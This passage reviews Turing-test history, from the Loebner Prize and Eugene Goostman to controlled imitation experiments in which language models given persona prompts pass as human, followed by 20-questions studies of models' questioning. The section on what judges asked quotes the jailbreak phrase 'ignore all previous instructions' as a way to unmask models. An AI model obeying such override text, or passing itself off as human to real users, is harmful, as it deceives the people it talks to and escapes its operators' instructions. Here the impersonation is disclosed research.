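In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic limits, which Loebner (2003) called a "horrible rule" in *Letters*. Judges could now type gibberish or ask trick questions, and the programs did considerably worse than before. Hutchens adds that all the judges that year worked in or wrote about the computer industry, so the open topics may not have been the only cause. Earlier, in the 1993 contest, which had three programs and five people, the judges mistook two of the people for programs, according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994).

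The rules for the larger prizes also changed. At first, a program would win the full cash prize if its median rank in an unrestricted test matched a human's. Loebner later required the gold medallist to handle sound and images too. In an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) wrote that he thought Turing had intended a more general test, and that he would have liked to include robotics. Hutchens objected that the sound and image requirement was so far beyond the technology of the time that it removed the main reason to enter.

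In 2001, a program had to fool half the judges in typed conversation to win silver, the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported. Under the rule in Loebner's announcement *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (2005), four judges each compared the program with a different human and divided 100 points between the two, with no ties. The program won silver if at least two judges gave it the larger share. This is one of the clearest pass rules written for a Turing-style test, but it depended on only four verdicts. A program that beat the human in only a quarter of such comparisons would still have about a 26% chance of silver.

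Loebner had hoped that the contest would measure the state of the art from year to year, but it changed too much to do so. Weintraub's program fooled five of ten judges in 1991, whereas 20 years later no program fooled any of the four judges at the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). Differences in topic, time and judges are a much likelier explanation for this drop than two decades of decline in the programs. Exeter also ran a junior contest, in which four schoolboys identified the machine every time in ten-minute rounds. They ranked Rosette, the adult judges' favourite, last of the four programs.

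From 2014 to 2018 the contest took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. In 2017 the organisers began sending whole messages at a time, so programs no longer benefited from simulating human typing. The last contest, at Swansea in 2019, was no longer a Turing test, because the members of the public who took part knew they were talking to programs. Seventeen programs competed, and Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won its fifth bronze.

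### Shieber, Minsky and Loebner's reply

Shieber's 1994 paper is the main critique of the Loebner Prize, and it begins with an example of a successful prize. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Hardly anyone was trying to build such an aircraft, so the prize had a clear purpose. Its goal was only just out of reach because the basic science already existed. A team won the prize in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*.

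Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize met neither condition. Its stated aim was to further the scientific understanding of complex human behaviour, but it was not designed as a controlled experiment. It had publicised AI without making it better understood. *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), in the newsletter of the Computer Museum, which hosted the first contest, announced that computers had "made history", while Epstein told the audience that he had learned how little progress had been made in 25 years. Because the judges had to keep to a topic and avoid tricks, a pass would no longer support Turing's inference that the machine was intelligent.

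To illustrate the distance to the goal, Shieber imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil within a year, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next one. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight, although scientists have meanwhile been learning about anatomy and the flight of birds. Shieber wanted Loebner to spend the money on an occasional award instead, which a committee would give for research that might one day contribute to Turing's goal.

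Loebner's reply appeared in the same issue of the journal. He wrote that he had wanted to develop the Turing test itself, since people had discussed it for decades and nobody had formally tried it. Poor early winners did not worry him, because they would encourage others to enter. He argued that a yearly contest would also leave time for long-term work, since there would always be another prize. He added that if people had tried to fly with springs, they might have learned about stress and strain sooner and improved the suspension of eighteenth-century mail coaches.

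Loebner was right that running the test would teach people about it. The committee learned that Turing had not specified what counts as passing, that the choice of confederate matters, and that judges mistake people for machines. But these findings are about the test, and most emerged in the first few years. The argument about long-term work is weaker. A serious laboratory could have worked for ten years and then entered, but it risked losing to a hobbyist's tricks, as Dennett told Salon, under rules that demanded little of entrants. Dennett had proposed a qualifying round on harder points of language, such as working out what pronouns refer to. Loebner refused, and Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned.

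Shieber was also right about where progress would come from. He expected many small results to lead, at some unpredictable time, to a dramatic demonstration, and he did not expect an annual contest to show that it was coming. The language models that now hold long conversations came out of research on predicting text, not attempts to win the bronze medal. However, his objection applies mainly to the bronze. A gold medal with a fixed, clearly written standard would have rewarded a fundamental advance and ignored short-term tricks. The weakness of his own alternative is that a committee has to recognise an important idea before it has been shown to work, and it is far from obvious that a committee in 1994 would have picked statistical text prediction.

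Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was more hostile and offered less argument. In 1995 he called the prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and promised $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to revoke it. He also hinted that Loebner had never made the rules for winning clear, which was a fair criticism of the gold medal rules. Loebner reasoned that Minsky would owe the $100 to whoever won the gold medal, since only that would end the contest, and he issued a press release naming Minsky as a co-sponsor.

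### Elbot and Eugene Goostman

In 2008 a program came close to the 30% figure. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised that year's contest with Huma Shah, and *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* describes its two stages. Judges met the programs one at a time in the preliminaries and alongside a human in the final, where they had five minutes to hold both conversations at once on a split screen, or about two and a half minutes for each party. Elbot, by Fred Roberts of the company Artificial Solutions, fooled three of the 12 judges, and two other programs fooled one judge each. A journalist from *The Times* made two of these five mistakes, one against Elbot and one against another program.

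One of the other two programs was Eugene Goostman, by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, in Ukraine, writing in a second language. Like PARRY, it had a persona that could explain away its mistakes. A judge could attribute ignorance to the boy's age, odd grammar to his nationality, and a sudden change of subject to either. The persona did not always help. In the selection round for the 2011 Loebner Prize, an audience at Exeter saw nine programs' answers to the same 20 questions side by side and voted for the most human-like. Eugene Goostman came eighth, with about 7% of the votes.

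In June 2012 the University of Reading held a separate contest at Bletchley Park for the centenary of Turing's birth, and the program fooled 29% of the judges. Two years later, it fooled ten of 30 judges (33%) at the Royal Society in London. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim. The 2012 result had attracted much less attention, although the difference between the two is only about one judge in a panel of 30.

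The organisers had some reason to take their contest seriously. Conversations could be about anything, and judges compared the program with a human at the same time, so the test was much closer to Turing's game than the Boston contest had been. But the claim that the program passed depended on treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Weintraub's program had met the same 30% standard in 1991, although the limits on topics helped it.

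Critics also objected to the persona. In the persona's defence, Turing allowed the machine to use tricks, and in 1950 he had suggested starting with a program that simulated a child's mind. But he meant to educate that program until it could converse as an adult, whereas Eugene Goostman's age was an excuse for what it did not know. A score of 33% might mean something if real 13-year-olds from Odessa had played the same game in English and scored about the same. Shortly after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, and it answered somewhere between two and four, perhaps three.

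## Controlled imitation tests of language models

The announcement about Eugene Goostman was based on 30 verdicts. Researchers have since turned from public contests to experiments, in which they recruit up to hundreds of judges and often publish the criterion for passing before they start. The best known are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments with five-minute conversations, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added one with 15-minute conversations. The 2026 paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and put the findings back in the news, under headlines such as The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test*.

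### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute game first with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human confederate. The judge used a split screen, with the confederate in one panel and a machine in the other. Judges could send each of them one message at a time, up to 300 characters long. When time ran out, or earlier if they wished, judges said which one they thought was human, how confident they were and why. The software delayed the machine's replies based on message length, so that its speed would not reveal that it was a machine. A typical conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had only eight messages, about four from each side.

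The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Before a conversation, Jones and Bergen gave a language model one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also included the participants' instructions and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they added a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had earlier tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that did best.

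The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

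Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if judges do not identify the human significantly more often than they would by guessing. This rule is easy to satisfy when the experiment is small or when bored judges click at random. The experiment included ELIZA to detect random clicking, which would have led judges to pick ELIZA as the human about half the time too.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games, and the 95% interval of about 67% to 78% is well above chance. No judge met this version of GPT-4.5 more than once, so one gullible judge could affect only one verdict. The evidence for Llama is weaker. The undergraduates picked it in 49 of 108 games, with an interval of 36% to 55%, so they may have been noticeably better than chance at spotting it. Under the 30% rule taken from Turing's forecast, both models would have passed overall even without the persona.

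### More human than the humans

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, so they could tell it from the human confederate but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Reversing every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in those same games.

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that a machine can at best equal a human at being human, so a properly run test should never give it a score above 50%. Jones and Bergen have a better explanation for such scores. Judges compare both parties with their own idea of how people write and how AI writes, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a particular person does. Even two humans would not always split the votes evenly, because one might be livelier or use more slang.

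If this explanation is right, the score depends heavily on the human confederates, who had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that the humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They did not test this, although the experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the 73% is due to the persona.

The persona accounts for much of GPT-4.5's score. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, yet its score doubled from 36% to 73% when it had a character to play. Without the character, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, with either group of judges. A test of intelligence ought to tell the two programs apart. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that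 requires.

Jones and Bergen do not think the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that ELIZA's replies also came from rules a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail trivially because it would say it was a language model. Developers could also train the character into the model, making a prompt unnecessary. These arguments are a fair defence of the claim that the system as a whole passed, but they leave open how much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

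They also argue that simple tricks cannot explain the result, because a machine has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with, and merely seeming plausible would not achieve that. But those people were strangers making small talk for course credit or a fee, and a well-chosen style may be enough to seem more human than they did.

### What the judges asked

In only 12% of the San Diego games did the judge ask questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like those in Turing's sample exchange. In 61% the judge made small talk about the other party's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% the judge asked whether the other party was human.

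Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences such as being in love, probably because a model's training text contains many descriptions of both. They did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either method, so it is hard to tell whether the methods work or whether the people who thought of them were better judges. Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program in 1991.

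When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they relied on how directly a party dealt with questions, or on its ignorance. To pass, a language model therefore has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers. One judge picked the human because that party "didn't know something that any AI should know".

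Judges' ideas about AI also explain some of ELIZA's votes. Several judges chose it as the human because they did not believe an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They expected a modern chatbot to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA was neither. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests human-likeness more directly than intelligence. In 1950, a machine that could not do intellectual tasks could not have seemed human, but machines now do well at arithmetic and chess, so judges look for other signs that they are talking to a person.

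### An easy version of the game

Rahimov and colleagues, at Ariel University in Israel, accept that the conversations seemed human but think the conditions made the test easy for the models. They argue that eight messages are too few to expose a weakness. Participants switched between judging and being judged, and received the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused them. They did not have to pass a quiz on the rules, and they earned no bonus for a correct verdict. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games, which Rahimov and colleagues see as evidence that the judges were not trying hard. This is probably true of some judges. If they either recognised ELIZA or guessed, a score of 23% would mean they guessed in 46% of games. But guessing moves a score towards 50%, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's score of 73%.

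They built a website to compare two versions of the test. In the simple version, a judge chatted for two minutes with one hidden party, which was always an AI, and then said whether it was human or AI. In the enhanced version, the judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes. Each participant had a single role and passed a quiz on the rules, and both humans earned an extra 50 cents if the judge was right. The table shows how often judges were right, with and without a prompt telling the model to act like a person with quirks, typos and slang.

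| Prompt | Simple version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Judges did much better in the enhanced version, but Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the number of parties, the quiz and the pay at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Jones and Bergen had already used two parties and five minutes, so the comparison is little help in predicting how the quiz and the bonus would have changed their results. Rahimov and colleagues also tested a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a four-hundredth as many parameters as the Llama model Jones and Bergen tested. With a persona, even this model fooled judges in 29% of the enhanced games.

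Rahimov and colleagues would eventually like to see a far more demanding test. Experienced judges would question the human and the machine for longer, by voice and video as well as text, and could ask them to build a website, make a presentation or place an order online. The human might be a professional, such as a software engineer. A machine that passed would have shown much more than skill at small talk. But both participants could also use the internet and other AI systems, so the judge would be comparing two machines if the human relayed an AI's answers.

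Jones and Bergen respond to the charge that their version was too easy by saying they ran what most people regard as the standard test, with three parties, five minutes, and ordinary people as both judge and confederate. These conditions match Turing's forecast fairly well, and he allowed the machine to use tricks. The persona also gave the machine less of an excuse than Eugene Goostman's did. The undergraduates' average age was about 21, so in that group the machine played someone of roughly the confederate's age, and the judge could compare the two.

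Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman that Turing used as his comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether GPT-4.5 imitates a person better than one person imitates another.

### Longer conversations

For the third experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people from Prolific and made every game last the full 15 minutes. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games and Llama in 56% of 151. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. Within this experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

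GPT-5's 59% is lower than the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored with the earlier Prolific group, but the extra ten minutes may not be the reason, because the model also changed. Llama is the fairer comparison because it was tested under both time limits. Its score on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. If tripling the length of the conversations helped judges, the effect was too small for this experiment to detect.

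Other researchers have reported much worse results for machines. Rahimov and colleagues describe an experiment by Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In another experiment, by Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp sessions of about seven minutes. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the 97% rate to the extra time. The choice of model is at least as likely an explanation, because judges in San Diego identified GPT-4o, without a persona, in 79% of five-minute games.

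The longest games so far took place in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected the machine to fail because Finnish makes up little of a model's training text and the spoken language differs markedly from the written one. Each judge asked a human and ChatGPT 5.2 a question, saw both answers together, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

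The times are a little misleading because participants both judged and answered questions in the same session, and the average judge asked only about five questions. The sample is also small. Of the judges who made up their minds, 52% were right, but the interval starts at 35% and the true figure could be as high as 67%. The software also gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

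In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen got their prompt from the model itself, by describing the experiment and asking it to suggest one. The resulting prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35, used to typing quickly on a phone, who hesitates, forgets details and never writes lists. Bergen had doubted that models could work out for themselves what seeming human requires, but this one apparently could when asked.

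### Skilled judges

Segersven and Henttonen also sorted 178 question-and-answer rounds by the kind of evidence the judge used. Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. This kind of evidence had looked reliable in earlier imitation games, in which people posed as members of a group they did not belong to, because human outsiders seldom get the slang right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, as they had in San Diego.

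General knowledge of AI seems to help less. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither reliably predicted how well they judged. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers whatever kind of question they asked. They may have benefited from common ground, since they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest student slang. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

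Common ground is greatest when the judge knows the person the machine is imitating. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built the Personal Imitation Game around this idea in *Who are you?*. The machine imitates one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and the researcher's friends and colleagues act as judges. When the machine competed against the real researcher, the judges chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the machine competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and the judges preferred the machine in seven. These later rounds restore the comparison in Turing's original game between a machine's imitation and a human's.

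Neither result differs significantly from guessing, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 rounds, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The game had set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, partly to stop judges from asking what they had given the person for a birthday. Acquaintances would presumably do better without that restriction. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related study, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which machine-written replies fooled strangers far more easily than people who knew the supposed writer.

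None of these experiments used professional judges with practice at the task. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct verdicts and giving judges feedback to learn from. They also suggest games of an hour or more. Some forecasting questions already require a two-hour adversarial test.

### Six tasks, and machines as judges

The largest study to test machine imitation beyond conversation is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. It collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing captions for pictures, naming a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people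 direct their attention. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges decided whether answers came from a person or a machine.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, explains the scoring. A judge sees one answer at a time, and half the answers are human. "Detectability" averages the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of AI answers that they call AI. It is 0.5 if judges cannot tell the difference and 1 if they always can. The earlier version tested 26 AI systems and gave these results for human judges on the language tasks.

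| Task | Human answers called human | AI answers called AI | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |

On average, judges were only slightly better than chance at identifying AI output. These averages combine results for good and bad systems. Judges recognised 60% of one model's captions as AI but only 37% of another's. Many of the systems were weak by later standards, which makes the judges' low accuracy more surprising.

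This is probably because the judges were only reading. In the conversation task they saw finished transcripts between parties who had not been trying to find out whether the other was a machine. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version, in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. The judges identified the machine every time, whether they could ask one, five, ten or 20 questions. Choosing the questions made far more difference than any change of length in these experiments. Someone reading a stranger's posts online is in the same position as the judges who only read.

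The imitation scores also correlated very little with the usual measures of performance on the same kinds of task. A caption can be accurate and still sound like a machine's, or be wrong in the way a person's would be. Zhang and colleagues therefore see imitation as a useful extra measurement. But the low correlation weakens the case for treating imitation as a measure of general ability, because such a measure should agree at least roughly with other tests of ability.

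Simple machine-learning programs trained to spot AI answers did much better than the human judges, so the answers contained clues that people missed. Large language models can also judge text without special training. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave models pairs of dialogues, one between two humans and one between a human and an AI. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, identified the all-human dialogue 78% of the time. For speech, however, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people did better than AI models. People judged spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, compared with an average of 45% for nine models and 63% for the best of them.

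## The 20-questions game

In an imitation game, a judge who asks well-chosen questions is more likely to identify the machine. The 20-questions game gives the machine the judge's role of asking questions. A player thinks of an object, and the machine asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions and then guesses the object. To play well, it seems to need broad everyday knowledge and a sense of which question to ask next. The result is easier to interpret than a judge's verdict on a conversation, because the machine either names the object or doesn't, and there is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can play.

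### Even and lopsided questions

Twenty yes/no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. If two objects produce the same sequence, the machine can only guess between them, so no strategy can reliably identify one object from a list of more than 2²⁰.

Entropy measures how much the machine still has to find out. If the objects have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. For *N* equally likely objects this is log₂ *N*, so 16 objects have an entropy of 4 bits, and halving the list removes one bit. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it.

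Suppose the object is one of 16 equally likely animals, of which eight are mammals and two have shells.

| Question | Answer | Chance | Animals left | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | Yes | 1/2 | 8 | 1 |
| Is it a mammal? | No | 1/2 | 8 | 1 |
| Does it have a shell? | Yes | 1/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Does it have a shell? | No | 7/8 | 14 | 0.19 |

A yes to the shell question gives 3 bits, but the answer is yes only an eighth of the time. A no gives 0.19 bits, so the average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits, about half as much as for the mammal question. In general, if the answer is yes with probability *q*, a question gives −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits on average, with a maximum of one bit when *q* is one half. Twenty questions with the same odds as the shell question would give about 10.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 1,900 objects, while twenty one-bit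 questions can distinguish about a million.

In a real game, people choose some objects, such as a dog, far more often than others, such as a sextant. This lowers the entropy, and a machine that knows the common choices can win games without asking especially good questions.

### Robin Burgener's 20Q

The best-known machine player is 20Q, which Robin Burgener, a self-taught programmer in Ottawa, wrote in 1988. He taught it 20 questions about a cat and passed it to friends on a floppy disk. He put it on the web in the mid-1990s, and a handheld toy followed in 2004.

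The patent application *Artificial neural network guessing method and game* (Burgener, 2006) describes a table that links every object to every question. Each cell holds a weight whose sign shows whether players usually answer yes or no for that object, and whose size shows how strong the link is. When a player answers yes to "Can it bite?", objects with a positive weight for that question move up the ranking and objects with a negative weight move down. For each question, the program then totals the yes weights and the no weights of the objects near the top. It asks the question with the closest totals, which gives a roughly even split without calculating entropy. Occasionally it instead picks a question that would confirm the top-ranked object.

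After the game, the program adjusts the weights of the object the player had in mind. If the object was a dog, the weight for biting might rise from 5,000 to 5,004, so one eccentric player changes very little. If the program guessed wrong, the player types in the right answer, and the program adds a new object to the table along with the player's answers to the questions. Burgener didn't need to enter facts about thousands of objects because the players did it.

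The program lowers an object's rank after a contrary answer but does not rule it out. Someone whose religion forbids pork may think of a pig and answer no to "Can you eat it?", but the pig can move back up the ranking when the player says that it has a curly tail. In Scienceline's *Twenty Questions, Ten Million Synapses* (2006), Burgener gives the example of a player who thinks of a horse but calls it a vegetable. By the sixth or seventh question, the program asks whether it has fur. Inconsistent answers can still lead to a wrong guess. A reader of Techdirt's *Teaching Artificial Intelligence Through Twenty Questions* describes two children passing a phone back and forth, one answering for a whale and the other for a toaster, and the program guessing a squirrel.

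Kelly's *20Q* (2005) reports that the web version guessed right 73% of the time after a million games, when it had about 10,000 objects and ten million links. A year later, Scienceline reported that it guessed right 80% of the time within 20 questions and 98% within 25. The toy had only the 2,000 most popular objects and 250,000 links, and according to Kelly it did better than the website because it had fewer objects to confuse.

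The arithmetic helps to explain these scores. Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely objects takes 13.3 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. Twenty questions therefore leave nearly seven bits to spare for mistaken answers and for questions that split the objects unevenly. If one answer in 20 is wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits, so 20 answers can carry 14.3 bits, which is still enough. If one in ten is wrong, 20 answers can carry only 10.6 bits, and the program needs about 25 questions.

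20Q also needed only a record of how players answered, whether or not their answers were true. Most players believed that rabbits are rodents and dolphins are fish, so the table recorded them that way. A zoologically correct table would probably have lost more games. Burgener called the program "sort of an idiot savant". It could not compose a question or use its table for anything except guessing. Its success shows that the game does not require general intelligence when it is limited to everyday objects and a fixed stock of questions.

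### Six models and 1,024 paragraphs

Language models have no table made for the game and have to compose their own questions. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, tested six of them. The questioner saw the opening paragraphs of *N* Wikipedia articles and had to find a secretly chosen one with exactly log₂ *N* questions, the fewest that can guarantee finding it. That is two questions for 4 paragraphs and ten for 1,024. A separate instance of the same model saw only the chosen paragraph and its title, and answered yes or no. Each model played 68 games, 408 in all.

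| Model | Games won, of 68 | First question answered yes | Questions about spelling, with 64 or more paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 41% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 34% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 22% | 0% |

Together, the five leading models won 95% of their games with 4 paragraphs but only 55% with 1,024. Potash explains the decline by supposing that every round has the same probability *p* of going right, whatever happened in the rounds before. A round goes right if the questioner asks a usable question and the answerer replies correctly. A game has log₂ *N* rounds and all of them must go right, so the probabilities multiply:

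win rate = *p*^(log₂ *N*)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(win rate) = log₂ *N* × log *p*. A plot of log(win rate) against the number of rounds, log₂ *N*, is therefore a straight line with slope log *p*. Potash estimated *p* at 0.928 from the five models. A game with 1,024 paragraphs has ten rounds, and 0.928¹⁰ is about 0.47, so the formula predicts that a model will win about 47% of such games.

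The five models actually won 22 of 40, or 55%. Chance could explain the gap, but so could the way Potash fitted the line. He did not require it to start at a win rate of 100% with zero rounds, so the fitted values are about 1.17 times what the formula gives and reach an impossible 101% with 4 paragraphs. Fitting the formula to the same nine win rates gives a *p* of about 0.95 and a prediction of 59% for 1,024 paragraphs. It is also uncertain whether the rounds are independent. Potash reports in the abstract that a test found no sign of dependence, but he writes in the results section that the data cannot settle the matter.

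The general lesson holds despite these doubts, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up when every step must go right. To win half its games, a model needs a *p* of 0.933 over ten rounds and 0.986 over fifty. A single wrong answer usually lost the game here, whereas 20Q could play on after one.

### How the games were lost

Potash used three of the models as judges to find out what first went wrong in each of the 124 lost games. Averaged over the judges, 51% of losses began with a wrong answer, which ruled out the right paragraph. In 46%, every answer was correct but the questions did not separate the right paragraph from the one the questioner named. In the other 3%, the questioner had enough information and still named the wrong paragraph.

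Claude Opus 5 lost 40 games, 32 of them because of wrong answers, and nearly all of those answers were a no that should have been a yes. Shown an article that introduced Daniella Alonso as an American actress, it answered no when asked whether the subject was a woman. The other five models lost 84 games between them, 52 because their questions did not separate the paragraphs. The game allows no spare questions, so splitting the paragraphs unevenly can lose it even when every answer is correct. In one game, Opus 5 reduced 16 paragraphs to nine, then five, three and two, with every answer correct, and then guessed wrong between the last two.

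Opus 5 finished last in the game, but when Anthropic released it, it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Its index score, later revised to 63, is well above the 57 of Kimi K3, which won the most games. If the game is supposed to measure general ability, this disagreement with the index indicates poor convergent validity.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design, since each model had to play both roles. Opus 5 lost mostly as the answerer, which is the person's role in 20Q. With a reliable partner, it might have ranked much higher. The order of the other five is also uncertain, because even the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is only marginally significant.

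A fault in the harness nearly changed the ranking as well. Gemini often ran out of space while it was still reasoning, and the software treated fragments of this reasoning as moves, including the question "How many of those are there?" Gemini lost all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs. After Potash corrected the fault and reran the games at a lower reasoning setting, Gemini won six of the eight.

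### Measuring each question

Win rates don't show whether a machine asked good questions or guessed well, so other researchers have measured how much information each question gains. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) used the world's 40 most populous cities as the possible answers. Identifying one of them takes 5.32 bits of information. Each model played 120 games, with a limit of 30 questions per game. A second model answered the questions, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. The questioner could see the remaining cities in half of the conditions, and only the earlier questions and answers in the other half. The table compares versions of two models that wrote out their reasoning first with versions that did not.

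| Model | Won, list shown | Bits per question | Won, list hidden | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |

Hiding the list made every model perform worse, with the largest drops in the versions without reasoning. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B's questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits (bottom row), which typically leaves only one or two cities, yet the model named the right one in just 8% of games. It apparently had trouble working out what the answers implied.

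A model that wins a game with a fixed list always gains 5.32 bits in total, so its gain per question depends only on how many questions it took and adds little to a simple count of them. Gain per question is more informative for games the model loses.

Researchers cannot count the objects that remain if there is no list of possible objects. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models guess 858 everyday objects without a list, asking up to 50 questions for each. To estimate information gain, they had another model turn each answer into a set of properties, such as "metal", and score how strongly the answer supported each one. They then measured how much these scores changed the overall estimate of the object's properties. Games in which this measure was one standard deviation higher were about 43% shorter. Some of that link may be automatic, because early answers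 probably change the estimate most and short games have only early answers.

In the same experiment, the win rate depended heavily on the instructions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B won 32% of games when it could ask only yes/no questions and 39% when it could ask anything, though about 94% of its questions were still yes/no questions. It tended to ask a series of nearly identical ones, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, in New York or in Germany. It won 80% when Hutson and colleagues forbade two questions of the same type in a row, and 97% when they made it ask open questions, such as what the object was made of.

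Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, scored each question before anyone answered it. They had a model predict the answer for every object in a pool, then used the predictions to calculate the share of the remaining entropy that the question was expected to remove. As a check, a person who did not know the scores chose the more useful question in each of 200 pairs, and agreed with the scores in 153.

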